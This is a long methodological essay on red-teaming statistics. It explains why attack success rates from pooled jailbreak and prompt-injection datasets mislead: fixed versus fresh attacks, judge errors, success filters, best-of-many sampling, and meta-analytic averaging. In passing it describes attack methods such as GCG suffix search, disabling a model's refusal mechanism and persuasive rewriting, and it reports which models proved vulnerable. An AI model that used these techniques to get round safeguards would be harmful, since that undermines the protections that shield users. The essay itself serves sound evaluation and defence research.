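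### Fixed and fresh attacks on the same models

Other researchers have compared fixed attacks with newly generated ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, including two that use extra instructions or markers to keep a model on its original task. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues tested seven defences on two small open models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared four kinds of attack on three Claude models.

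| Study | Target | ASR with fixed attacks | ASR with fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Two defences based on prompting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, average over defences of the highest ASR | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Near zero | 5–9% |
| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | 0% after correcting one grading error | Just under 4% |

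The fresh attacks did better in every comparison, but the size of the difference depends on the study's design. He et al. ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the fresh ones on only 40, a "vulnerable subset" chosen separately for each model. The fixed attacks might also have scored above 21.7% on those 40 cases. With so few cases, each one changes the score by 2.5 points, and reporting the most successful of six fresh attack methods could also raise the result by chance. The 20-point difference is therefore probably too large. On the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 11.5 points.

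The study by Nasr and colleagues does not have the subset problem, and they found a far larger gap. However, their attackers could revise each attack many times in response to the target, so they had more attempts as well as new wording.

The Claude study gives some idea of how much new wording achieves without feedback. A single persuasive rewrite of each request succeeded 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1, within one percentage point of the success rate of a search that kept revising its attacks. Single rewrites succeeded only 3.00% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5, and feedback mattered much more against those two models.

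Old techniques often still work when someone reimplements them. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attack methods and tested them on ten models. Twenty of the methods had an ASR of at least 50% on six or more models. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues took most of their techniques from public sources but wrote new versions, because they expected providers to have blocked exact copies of well-known prompts.

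Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of these techniques and 500 guided by experts. None of the attacks adapted to the target's responses. The researchers counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The random combinations included 63 universal attacks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert-guided combinations included 385 on Grok and 231 on Gemini, but neither search found any universal attacks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A dataset of old prompts could therefore seem ineffective against a model that is still vulnerable to the techniques behind them.

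### Release dates in a pooled corpus

Pooling datasets from different years makes it hard to tell whether newer models are more robust or have just had more exposure to the attacks. Huang and colleagues applied 11 published attack methods to 60 harmful questions and ran the 660 resulting attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models. Attack success rates generally fell with newer models, which they interpret as a sign of better safety training. But the same trend could arise because they generated the attacks using Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini, or because the developers of newer models had had more time to study the published methods.

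How much a newer model appears to improve on an older one depends on the share of old attacks in the pool. Suppose 40% of unfamiliar attacks succeed on each of two models, and training on a dataset lowers the attack success rate (ASR) on that dataset to 5%. One model came out before 2023. The other came out in 2026, after its developer had trained it on a dataset from 2023. On a pool of 800 attacks from that dataset and 200 written after both models were released, the older model's ASR is 40% and the newer model's is 12%. With 200 old attacks and 800 new ones, the older model's ASR is still 40% but the newer model's is 33%, so the apparent improvement shrinks from 28 points to 7.

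Statistical adjustment cannot fully solve this problem. The time between an attack and a model's release equals the release date minus the attack's date, so a regression cannot separate the linear effects of all three. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with age, year of birth and calendar year. A better approach is to test every model on attacks written after the newest model was released, since no developer could have trained on them. The attackers should also put equal effort into each model, so that the attacks do not favour some models.

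A newer model can have a much lower ASR than an older one even after the attacks selected on the older model are removed. On the Arena benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro had an ASR of 16%, against 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but of the two, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was a source of attacks. Even if all 344 attacks kept for Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on it again, removing them would lower its ASR only to about 37%, and would raise Gemini 3 Pro's to at most about 18%. The older model's own attacks therefore cannot explain most of the difference, though the remaining attacks were selected on other models.

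Later versions are not always more robust. Timm and colleagues found that the number of expert-guided universal attacks in biology fell from ten for Grok 4.3 to zero for Grok 4.5, but the numbers in the other four areas were similar or higher. Persuasive rewriting also worked much better against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5.

### Fixed sets as regression tests

Software engineers use regression tests to check that old faults have not returned after a change. A fixed set of attacks suits this purpose because it is easy to run and stays the same for every version. Keeping only successful attacks helps here, since the aim is to recheck known failures.

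If a newer model fails a test made of old attacks, the result matters because anyone could break the model by copying an existing prompt. A pass is less informative. Timm and colleagues make the same distinction for their own minimum standard, which uses new versions of known techniques. They say a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, but one that passes is not necessarily secure.

A pass is evidence that one version of a model, with particular settings and a particular judge, resisted the listed attacks in a stated number of attempts. Even if none of those attacks succeeded, some could succeed on another attempt. If an evaluator runs n attacks once each, independently, and none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on their average chance of success is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 attacks. This limit does not apply to attacks outside the list.

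Regression tests are most useful for comparing successive versions of one model. If the attack success rate rises from zero to 2% after an update, the developer can look at which attacks have started working again and what changed. Developers can still use the set this way after training on it, but the training makes it a poor guide to how the model will handle new attacks.

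## Making categories and success criteria comparable

Teams that build red-team datasets often define the same terms differently. One team counts any response that isn't a refusal as a success, while another counts only responses that could cause real harm. Merging their attacks mixes these definitions, both in the measured success rate and in the filters that decided which attacks to keep. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they combine studies that measured the same trait in different ways. They use retrospective harmonization, which means recoding data after collection so that one analysis can cover all the studies.

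### How epidemiologists harmonize studies

*Maelstrom Research guidelines for rigorous retrospective data harmonization* (Fortier, Raina and colleagues, 2016) divides the work into steps. Researchers first settle their question, find out how each study collected its data, and choose which studies to include. They then define the target variables that the combined dataset should contain. The definition of body weight, for example, specifies the unit and whether self-reported weights are acceptable. Loosening a definition allows more studies to be included, but their measurements may not be equivalent.

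The next step is to judge whether each study can supply each variable. *The Need for Standardized Data Collection to Improve Harmonization and Pooling* (Allegra, Lodico and colleagues, 2026) uses three grades. Harmonization is complete if the study's data yield the variable exactly as defined, partial if they yield it with loss of information, and impossible if the data are missing or insufficient. Of 18 Italian studies of dementia, eight allowed complete harmonization of body mass index and six allowed partial harmonization, while only four allowed complete harmonization of depression.

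When researchers then transform the data, converting pounds to kilograms loses no information, but turning a scale into a yes-or-no variable can lose a great deal. *Pooling individual participant data from randomized controlled trials* (van Wanrooij, Hoevenaar-Blom and colleagues, 2020) measured this loss for 91 recoded variables from three dementia-prevention trials by calculating how much of the variation in each new variable the original data explained. The median was 97% for regrouped categories but 54% for continuous measurements cut into categories. In a simulation, cutting a scale in two lost the least information when the two groups were equal in size. Attacks on a well-defended model rarely succeed, so reducing a judge's graded scores to success or failure creates unequal groups and is likely to be one of the conversions that lose more information.

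Checking and documentation come last. The protocol in *Socioeconomic inequalities in reach, compliance and effectiveness of lifestyle interventions among workers* has researchers recode a copy of each trial's data, compare the result with the raw data and write a codebook. Checking individual records can also reveal faults that no summary would show. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* (Tierney, Vale and colleagues, 2015) describes a cancer trial in which every patient who joined during one six-month period received chemotherapy because the radiotherapy equipment was unavailable. The researchers excluded those patients from the comparison.

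Even in epidemiology, many projects seem to neglect these last steps. Of the 34 large harmonization projects Fortier and colleagues surveyed, only four mentioned validating the harmonized data and five mentioned documenting the process.

### Target variables for a red-team record

The estimand determines the target variables for a red-team dataset. Someone who wants to know how often a single response gives usable help with a cybercrime needs the category of each goal, a verdict on whether the help is usable, and the result of one response per goal. To study selection as well, they need to know how each attack entered the dataset. The table applies the three grades to these variables.

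| Target variable | Complete | Partial | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm category | The goal itself | A label broader than the target category | No goal and no label |
| Success under a new criterion | The goal and the full response | A graded score from a judge with a similar criterion | Only a yes-or-no verdict under another criterion |
| Success rate for one response per goal | Verdicts on all responses to each goal | The number of attempts up to the first success | Only the best response to each goal |
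| Chance that an attack was kept | The filter rule and the results for rejected attacks | The filter rule only | Neither |

A dataset may have enough information to recode one variable but not another. For example, a list of successful prompts and their goals is enough to assign harm categories, but if it omits the responses, researchers can't apply a new definition of success without running the prompts again.

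Much of the missing information may still exist outside the published files. Ventresca, Schünemann and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis*, advise researchers to request the study protocol, analysis plan and annotated forms along with the data. The equivalents for red teaming are the judge's prompt and cutoff, the model version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the settings that control randomness. Obtaining such material can be slow. Ventresca and colleagues needed six and a half years to collect and analyse the data for their own meta-analysis of 19 studies.

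### One taxonomy for three datasets

*UnifiedBench* is an example of making one variable, the harm category, comparable across datasets. It combines all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench, 80 from JailbreakBench and ten that the team wrote. Its seven categories are physical harm, cybercrime, privacy, disinformation, toxicity, compliance and illegal activities.

The team kept the labels from HarmBench and JailbreakBench where they matched one of the seven categories, and sorted the other requests by hand. AdvBench has no labels, so two annotators independently read all its requests and gave each one the most specific category that fitted. "Illegal activities" included only requests that fitted no other category.

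The categories describe how a response would cause harm rather than what the response is about, so the team broke up HarmBench's "general harm" and JailbreakBench's "economic harm" and moved their requests to other categories. It also merged sexual content with illegal activities, reasoning that both test whether a model complies with something it should refuse for legal or normative reasons. A developer can't tell from the merged category whether a model is weak on sexual content in particular.

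Medical researchers accept similar losses. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* quotes a project that combined type 1 and type 2 diabetes as "history of diabetes". The combined variable is adequate for recording who has had diabetes but would be a poor basis for studying treatment, which differs between the two types.

Requests with the same label can still differ in ways that affect success. AdvBench supplies 64% of the pool. A language model without the usual safeguards wrote its requests from a few handwritten examples, so their style may differ from that of the other two datasets. JailbreakBench took 45 of its 100 requests from earlier datasets, but *UnifiedBench* removed only 20 duplicates. The other 25 could be reworded versions of requests already in the pool or come from parts of the earlier datasets that *UnifiedBench*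 left out.

The compliance category shows how a difference in source can look like a difference in harm. It covers requests that take a deployed model outside the role its operator set, such as asking a shop's chatbot to discuss competitors. The three source datasets had too few of these, so the team wrote ten. It then tested two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, on ten undisguised requests from each category. Human reviewers found that each model gave unsafe responses to 10% of all 70 requests but to 40% of the compliance requests. Without that category, the rate for each model is 5%.

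The team concludes that safety training protects models less well against breaches of an operator's limits than against conventional harm. That may be true, but the team probably wrote most of the compliance requests it tested, so their wording could also explain the higher success rate. The sample is also small, and four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. A better test would compare requests from several sources on the same kind of harm.

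### Definitions passed on through reuse

People who reuse a dataset usually adopt its definition of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that the practitioners they interviewed rarely questioned these definitions afterward. Some had also made their own selections. One focused on illegal activities because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious, and another removed 100 copyright requests from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Two datasets that cite HarmBench may therefore contain different requests.

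A dataset also inherits definitions from the filters used to build it, though this is harder to see. One practitioner searched a collection of conversations for adversarial prompts and kept only those whose responses the judge model Llama Guard had classed as harmful. If Llama Guard missed a harmful response, the prompt is absent from the new dataset. Anyone who merges that dataset with others can judge the remaining prompts by a different standard, but the selection will still reflect Llama Guard's standard.

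Practitioners also disagreed with simple definitions of success or found them hard to apply. Some responses began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content anyway. One interviewee pointed out that a model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with fictional steps that would not work. This counts as a success if the model only has to engage with the request, but not if it has to give dangerous help.

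Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, so the interviews cannot show how common these practices are. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides some figures from a review of 76 red-teaming papers. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the decision to an existing model, and 23 gave no definition. Some papers combined approaches. In many of these papers, the meaning of "success" therefore depends on a judge or dataset that someone else built.

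### Eight evaluators on the same responses

Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to identical responses to measure how much the choice of judge matters. They used all 520 AdvBench requests, two older models (Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) and two attacks. One attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes a model comply. The other disables the part of the model's internal processing that produces refusals.

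One of the eight evaluators searched for stock refusal phrases. Three were ready-made classifiers: Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI's moderation tool. The other four prompted GPT-4o to judge the response on a scale or with a yes or no, with or without explicit criteria for harm. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 GCG responses by hand, using a written standard. For requests about weapons or hacking, a response counted if it gave steps, even ones that would not work. For fake news, the response had to be plausibly harmful, so an obvious joke did not count.

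| Evaluator | ASR on Llama 2 | ASR on Llama 3 | Judged successes, both models | Share confirmed by the human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 4.2% | 5.0% | 48 | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 68 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 65 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 33 | 82% |
| OpenAI moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 58 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 48 | 67% |
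| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 50 | 76% |
| GPT-4o, scale, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 65 | 63% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 47 | 83% |

Both the lowest and highest attack success rates (ASR), 1.9% and 7.7%, come from different evaluators scoring the same 520 Llama 3 responses. The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 2 look weaker, while OpenAI's tool makes Llama 3 look weaker. The human labels show little difference between the models, and the other six evaluators put them within one percentage point of each other. Only the gap in OpenAI's scores remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

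The two evaluators disagree with the human labels for different reasons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 human-labelled successes on Llama 3, and 14 of the 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's tool evaluates the response without the request, and it flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that humans had not labelled as successes. Of these, 32 contained refusal phrases, and most of those were responses to requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool apparently flagged these refusals because they mentioned a weapon.

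ASR also depends on the cutoff for counting a response as a success. When a GPT-4o judge scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave an ASR of 4.6%, but counting only the maximum score gave 1.3%. Another judge's scores clustered at the ends of a scale from 0 to 10, so its ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% when the cutoff changed. Making cutoffs comparable therefore requires the individual scores, because changing the cutoff can greatly affect one judge's ASR and barely affect another's.

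Large differences held up better across evaluators than small ones. Disabling refusals worked far more often than GCG under all eight evaluators, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

The human labels are a useful reference, but they come from one person, and Wan and colleagues do not treat them as ground truth. Another annotator might have accepted more of the fake news, but it is harder to explain the refusals that OpenAI's tool flagged as a difference of opinion.

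### A judge with different error rates on different models

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors. For one response per goal, it is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here α is the true attack success probability. TPR, the true positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. The first term is the contribution of real successes, and the second is that of false positives.

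In one example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. The expected ASR is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. The judge therefore has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second. It makes the same proportion of mistakes on both, but they are more often missed successes on the first model and false successes on the second. Using the same judge for every model, or checking only its overall accuracy, does not make the scores comparable.

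In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier detected 17 of the 22 human-labeled successes on Llama 2 (77%) but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3 (38%). OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged about 2% of the human-labeled failures on Llama 2 and 7% of those on Llama 3. These differences in error rates are large enough to produce the two opposite rankings even if the models don't really differ.

A judge's error rates on one dataset may not apply to another. In the *UnifiedBench* tests, a small version of Llama Guard 3 missed five of the 14 responses that human reviewers called unsafe and wrongly flagged none. Some of the five presented harmful instructions as education or consumer advice. A larger version, tested by Wan and colleagues, mostly made the opposite error. It missed three of 48 successes and wrongly flagged 20 failures. The two tests differed in the size of the judge, its prompt and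 the human standard, and any of these could explain the difference in errors.

A judge's errors can also depend on the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that strings of odd characters may cause the target model to produce irrelevant text that judges misclassify as compliance. If so, a judge would overstate the success of these attacks compared with attacks in ordinary language, and a success filter based on that judge would keep too many of them.

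If the judge's error rates on a particular model are known, rearranging the formula gives the true rate as (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For the first model in the example, this is (46 − 16) / (76 − 16), or 50%. Estimating the error rates requires human labels for a sample of that model's responses, including ones the judge labeled as failures.

### False successes among kept attacks

A small false positive rate can do much more damage to a filtered dataset than to an unfiltered one. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge detects 90% of successes and wrongly passes 1% of failures. Out of 10,000 attacks, the judge passes 90 of the 100 successes and 99 of the 9,900 failures. It labels nearly 99% of all responses correctly, but a filter that keeps every attack it passes keeps 189, of which only about 48% worked.

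In general, the share of kept attacks that truly worked is

TPR × α / [TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)].

This share depends strongly on how often attacks succeed. With the same judge, it rises to 91% if 10% of attacks succeed and to 99% if half do. Attacks kept for a robust source model are therefore more likely to be false successes than attacks kept for a weak one. Taking equal numbers of attacks from each source model, so that attacks on weak models don't dominate the dataset, increases the proportion of false successes.

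The last column of the table above shows the same problem in real data. About 5% of the GCG attacks succeeded according to the human labels. If Wan and colleagues had built a dataset from only the GCG attacks that an evaluator judged successful, between 22% and 83% of those attacks would have been successes by the human labels, depending on the evaluator. Disabling refusals worked far more often, so datasets built the same way from those responses would probably contain a smaller share of false successes, but nobody labelled those responses by hand.

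A second judge can remove many of the mistakes. In the example with 10,000 attacks, suppose the second judge has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Keeping only attacks that both judges pass would leave about 81 real successes and one false success. The benefit is much smaller if the judges share a weakness, such as accepting any response without a refusal phrase. Two judges built on the same language model or the same definition of harm may well share one.

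### One response against the best of 392

Even with a perfect judge, two datasets can combine attempts differently. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise an extreme case, in which one response was compared with the best of 392. The one response came from GCG, which refined its added string of characters over 500 steps. The researchers then generated a response with the final string. For the other method, they tried 49 combinations of model settings and generated eight responses with each. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one.

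With 392 independent responses per goal, a 1% chance of success per response becomes about a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 chances, using strings from different steps of its search.

More attempts also magnify the effect of judge errors. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its responses as compliant, with each error independent of the others. With 392 responses per goal, the judge will mark at least one response as compliant for 98% of goals. The real figure would usually be lower, because many judge errors recur on similar responses. Even so, a false positive rate that barely affects single-response scores can account for most of a best-of-many score.

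Converting a single-attempt success rate into the share of goals achieved within several attempts requires results for each goal. Suppose 20% of single attempts succeed in each of two datasets. In the first, a fifth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, so ten attempts per goal still achieve only 20% of the goals. In the second, each attempt at any goal has an independent 20% chance of success, so ten attempts per goal achieve about 89% of the goals.

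Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own experiments. When they made a Llama 2 model's output more random, the success rate for single responses stayed at about 20% over most of the range, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose. The added randomness gave many goals that had almost never succeeded a small chance of success, and 49 attempts were often enough to produce one.

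If a dataset has a verdict for every response, an evaluator can calculate the rate for any smaller number of attempts. For a goal with c successes in n responses, the chance that K responses drawn at random include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. A goal with four successes in 392 responses counts as a full success under the best-of-392 rule. For 49 responses, the chance is about 42%, and for one response it is 1%. Averaging these chances over all goals gives a rate that the evaluator can compare with a dataset that used 49 attempts or one.

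### What stored responses can repair

When datasets include stored responses, an evaluator can rescore them with a new judge, using one criterion and one cutoff for every dataset. The evaluator can also remove false successes and check a sample by hand for each model. Medical researchers depend on raw data for the same reason. *Individual patient data meta-analysis of acupuncture for chronic pain* explains that some trials reported the average change in pain and others the share of patients whose pain fell by a certain amount, such as a third. Researchers cannot combine those summaries, but they can use the raw data to calculate either one for every trial.

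Rejudging can correct both false successes and false failures only if the dataset includes responses that the first judge called failures. In Wan and colleagues' test, OpenAI's moderation tool counted 58 of the GCG responses as successes. Rejudging those 58 by the human standard would reduce them to 13. But a dataset filtered to the tool's successes would omit another 35 real ones, 23 of them responses to misinformation requests, a category the tool does not cover. After rejudging, the dataset would contain only real successes, but it would still look as if misinformation attacks rarely work.

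Some mismatches require new runs. If one team made a single attempt per goal and another made 50, an evaluator can reduce the second team's results to one attempt but cannot extend the first team's to 50. Differences in system prompt, model version or randomness change the responses, so rescoring them with a new judge cannot remove the mismatch. Rescoring may also miss harmful content if a dataset stored only the beginning of each response. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such mismatches are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs, and they ran their own experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough. New runs may also be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the source model.

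New runs cannot restore attacks that the compilers discarded, so an evaluator has to ask the original team for its logs or collect attacks again. Tierney and colleagues describe 14 meta-analyses of cancer treatments in which researchers used such requests to recover data on about 1,800 patients whom the original trials had left out of their analyses. Without those patients, the results would have been biased in favour of the new treatments, though usually only slightly. The bias in red-team datasets is likely to be larger, because their compilers excluded most of the missing attacks for having failed.

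## Combining datasets that disagree

Datasets that use the same categories, judge and number of attempts can still give very different success rates for the same target model. The average of those rates depends on which source models supplied the attacks and how much weight each dataset has. Copied attacks can make the average look more certain than it is.

### Source shares

In the earlier two-model example, A and B both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 6%. On attacks kept for A, A's rate is 66.7% and B's is 13.3%. On attacks kept for B, the rates are reversed. In a pool, each model's rate is the average of its rates on the two sets, weighted by the number of attacks from each source. The table adds a third equally robust model, N, which nobody used as a source. N resembles A and B as much as they resemble each other, so its rate is 13.3% on both sets.

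| Attacks kept for A | Attacks kept for B | Rate on A | Rate on B | Rate on N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 53.3% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| 200 | 200 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 300 | 26.7% | 53.3% | 13.3% |

With 300 attacks kept for A and 100 for B, A looks twice as vulnerable as B. If the shares are reversed, B looks twice as vulnerable as A. With equal shares, A and B look equally vulnerable, but N still looks three times as robust as either. A close relative of A would not have N's advantage, because attacks kept for A would often work on that relative too.

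Unequal shares of successful attacks can come from unequal effort. If the success rate is 6% on both A and B, attackers need about 5,000 attempts on A to find 300 successes and about 1,700 on B to find 100. A then looks more vulnerable only because people attacked it three times as often.

Using more source models reduces N's advantage but does not remove it. If m source models supply equal shares and every pair is related as A and B are, each source model's rate is 13.3% + 53.3%/m. With ten sources, each source model's rate is 18.7%, about five percentage points above the rate for a model that was never a source.

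The Arena benchmark shows how uneven the shares can be. Dziemian and colleagues list the number of attacks kept for each source model, and the table groups the models by developer or type.

| Source models | Attacks kept | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-weight models (Qwen3 VL, DeepSeek V3.1, SecAlign 70B, Kimi K2 Thinking) | 957 | 35.7% |
| Two Amazon Nova models | 587 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 | 12.8% |
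| Three Claude models | 337 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 272 | 10.2% |
| Grok 4 | 182 | 6.8% |

The seven models in the first three rows were generally easier to attack, and they supply 70% of the benchmark, compared with 54% if every model had an equal share. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplies more attacks than the three Claude models combined. The shares also depend on the contest's schedule and the models' abilities. GPT-5.1 joined late, and three of the open-weight models could not take part in the scenarios with screenshots, so all four had fewer chances to supply attacks.

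These shares affect the measured rates. If all 13 sources had equal weight, the attacks kept for Claude Opus 4.5 would make up 7.7% of the benchmark instead of 1.6%. At least half of those attacks worked on Opus again, and the published transfer rates imply that its ASR would then be at least 4.8%, compared with the reported 2.5%.

### Dataset shares

Merging whole datasets raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pools 69,454 harmful requests from 13 public red-team sources. WildJailbreak supplies 70% of the requests, while AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench together supply 1.4%. If a model complied with 10% of the WildJailbreak requests and 50% of the requests from every other source, its compliance rate would be 22% across all the pooled requests, but the average of its 13 source rates would be 47%.

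*SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, presents an even larger pool called JailbreakDB, with 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. It recommends sampling as evenly as possible across sources when testing defences, and reporting each source's result along with the unweighted average. This keeps the largest source from dominating the result. But an unweighted average gives a source with 97 requests as much influence as one with 48,429, and it counts a dataset copied from another as a separate source.

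Selecting requests by success rate can also unbalance a dataset that began with equal numbers from each source. For its main experiment, which did not use JailbreakDB, *SoK* sampled 100 harmful requests each from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench. It ran them undisguised on 29 models, then kept the 50 with the highest average success rate and the 50 with the lowest. JailbreakBench supplied 29 of the high-success requests and eight of the low-success ones. AIR-Bench supplied two of the high-success requests and 34 of the low-success ones, so anyone who used only the high-success half would learn almost nothing about AIR-Bench's requests.

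The sources may also cover different harms. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) grouped prompts from several benchmark datasets by meaning and found six clusters. The datasets covered these clusters unevenly. For example, one concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. Changing the dataset weights therefore also changes the mix of harms.

### Common-effect and random-effects averages

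Medical researchers have standard methods for averaging studies that disagree, but red-teaming researchers seem not to have adopted them. A December 2026 search of the preprint server arXiv found no meta-analysis of attack success rates, though it did not cover other databases. Some of the benchmark descriptions in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) show why pooling isn't always sensible. SafetyBench, for example, has 11,435 multiple-choice questions that test whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour, so an average of its scores and jailbreak success rates would have no clear meaning.

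An invented example can show how the standard methods would treat results that do measure the same thing. Suppose an evaluator runs one target model on four datasets of 200 attacks each and finds ASRs of 5%, 10%, 30% and 55%. Meta-analysts usually convert such rates to log odds, which have no upper or lower limit. For dataset j, with nⱼ attacks and a success rate of pⱼ, the log odds and their approximate variance are

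yⱼ = ln[pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)] and vⱼ = 1 / [nⱼpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)].

A common-effect model assumes that all four datasets have the same underlying rate and that their results differ only by chance. It weights each dataset by its precision, wⱼ = 1/vⱼ, which gives the mean

μ = Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

Here μ is −0.78, which corresponds to an ASR of 31% (95% confidence interval 28% to 35%). Three of the four observed rates lie outside that interval, so the assumption of a single rate is wrong.

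A random-effects model assumes instead that the underlying log odds vary between datasets, usually with a normal distribution of variance τ² (tau squared). Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for medical reviewers, attribute the simplest version to DerSimonian and Laird, who published it in 1986. This version adds τ² to each variance, so the weights become wⱼ* = 1/(vⱼ + τ²) and the mean becomes

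M = Σⱼ wⱼ*yⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ*.

In the example τ² is 1.57 and M is −1.42, which corresponds to an ASR of 19%.

| ASR | Log odds | Common-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | 8.0% | 24.2% |
| 10% | −2.20 | 15.1% | 24.9% |
| 30% | −0.85 | 35.3% | 25.4% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 41.6% | 25.5% |

The simple average of the four rates is 25%, but neither pooling model produces that figure. On the log-odds scale, an estimate is most precise when about half the attacks succeed. The dataset with an ASR of 55% therefore has five times the common-effect weight of the same-sized dataset with an ASR of 5%. Success filters tend to move low rates towards the middle, so when the target model is robust, this weighting gives filtered datasets more influence.

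The random-effects weights are nearly equal because τ² is much larger than any of the four variances. The mean is still below 25% because it is an average of log odds. Converting it back to a rate gives the ASR of the median dataset in the assumed distribution, while the average ASR across that distribution is about 25%.

Both calculations fail if none of the attacks in a dataset succeed, because the log odds are undefined. Analysts often add half a success and half a failure, but this turns zero successes in 20 attacks into a rate of 2.4% and zero in 276 into 0.2%. Deeks and colleagues warn that many standard methods are unsuitable for rare events, and successful attacks are often rare when the target model is robust. A logistic regression with a random effect for each dataset uses the counts directly, so it doesn't need the adjustment.

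### Measuring the disagreement

Cochran's Q, named after the statistician William Cochran, tests whether chance alone could explain the differences between datasets. With k datasets,

Q = Σⱼ wⱼ(yⱼ − μ)².

If the four datasets had the same underlying rate, Q would average k − 1, or 3, and would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. In the example it is 128. DerSimonian and Laird's method uses the excess to estimate the variance between datasets:

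τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σⱼ wⱼ − Σⱼ wⱼ² / Σⱼ wⱼ].

This is where the value of 1.57 comes from. Restricted maximum likelihood, the default method in Cochrane's software since 2024, gives about 1.90. With only four datasets, any method's estimate of τ² is very uncertain.

The best-known measure is I², which Deeks and colleagues trace to work by Higgins and Thompson in 2002. It estimates the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences rather than chance:

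I² = [Q − (k − 1)] / Q,

or zero if Q is smaller than k − 1. In the example it is 98%. That sounds like a description of how far apart the datasets are, but it depends heavily on their size. Suppose four datasets of 20,000 attacks each have ASRs of 28%, 29%, 31% and 32%. For most purposes these results agree, yet I² is 97% because the datasets are so large that chance explains very little of even a small difference. If the original four datasets had only 20 attacks each and the same rates, I² would fall to 77%.

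*Mistakes Related to Heterogeneity* uses exam scores to explain a more useful measure. If a class's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, most students will score within about 40 points of the mean. That range, called a prediction interval, shows directly how much the scores vary. For a meta-analysis, Deeks and colleagues give the 95% prediction interval as

M ± t × √[τ² + SE(M)²],

where SE(M) = 1/√(Σⱼ wⱼ*) is the standard error of the random-effects mean. The multiplier t is the value that a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.5% of the time. In the example SE(M) is 0.64 and t is 3.18. The interval runs from −5.89 to 3.04 in log odds, or from 0.3% to 95% in ASR. A fifth dataset of the same kind could give almost any result.

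Part of that width comes from having so few datasets. If the mean and τ² were known exactly, the range would be 2% to 74%. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals only when there are a reasonable number of studies, such as five or more, because four results are little basis for assuming a normal distribution. They also advise considering whether to calculate an average at all when results vary this much. For these four datasets, listing each dataset's rate and how each team chose its attacks would be more informative than either average.

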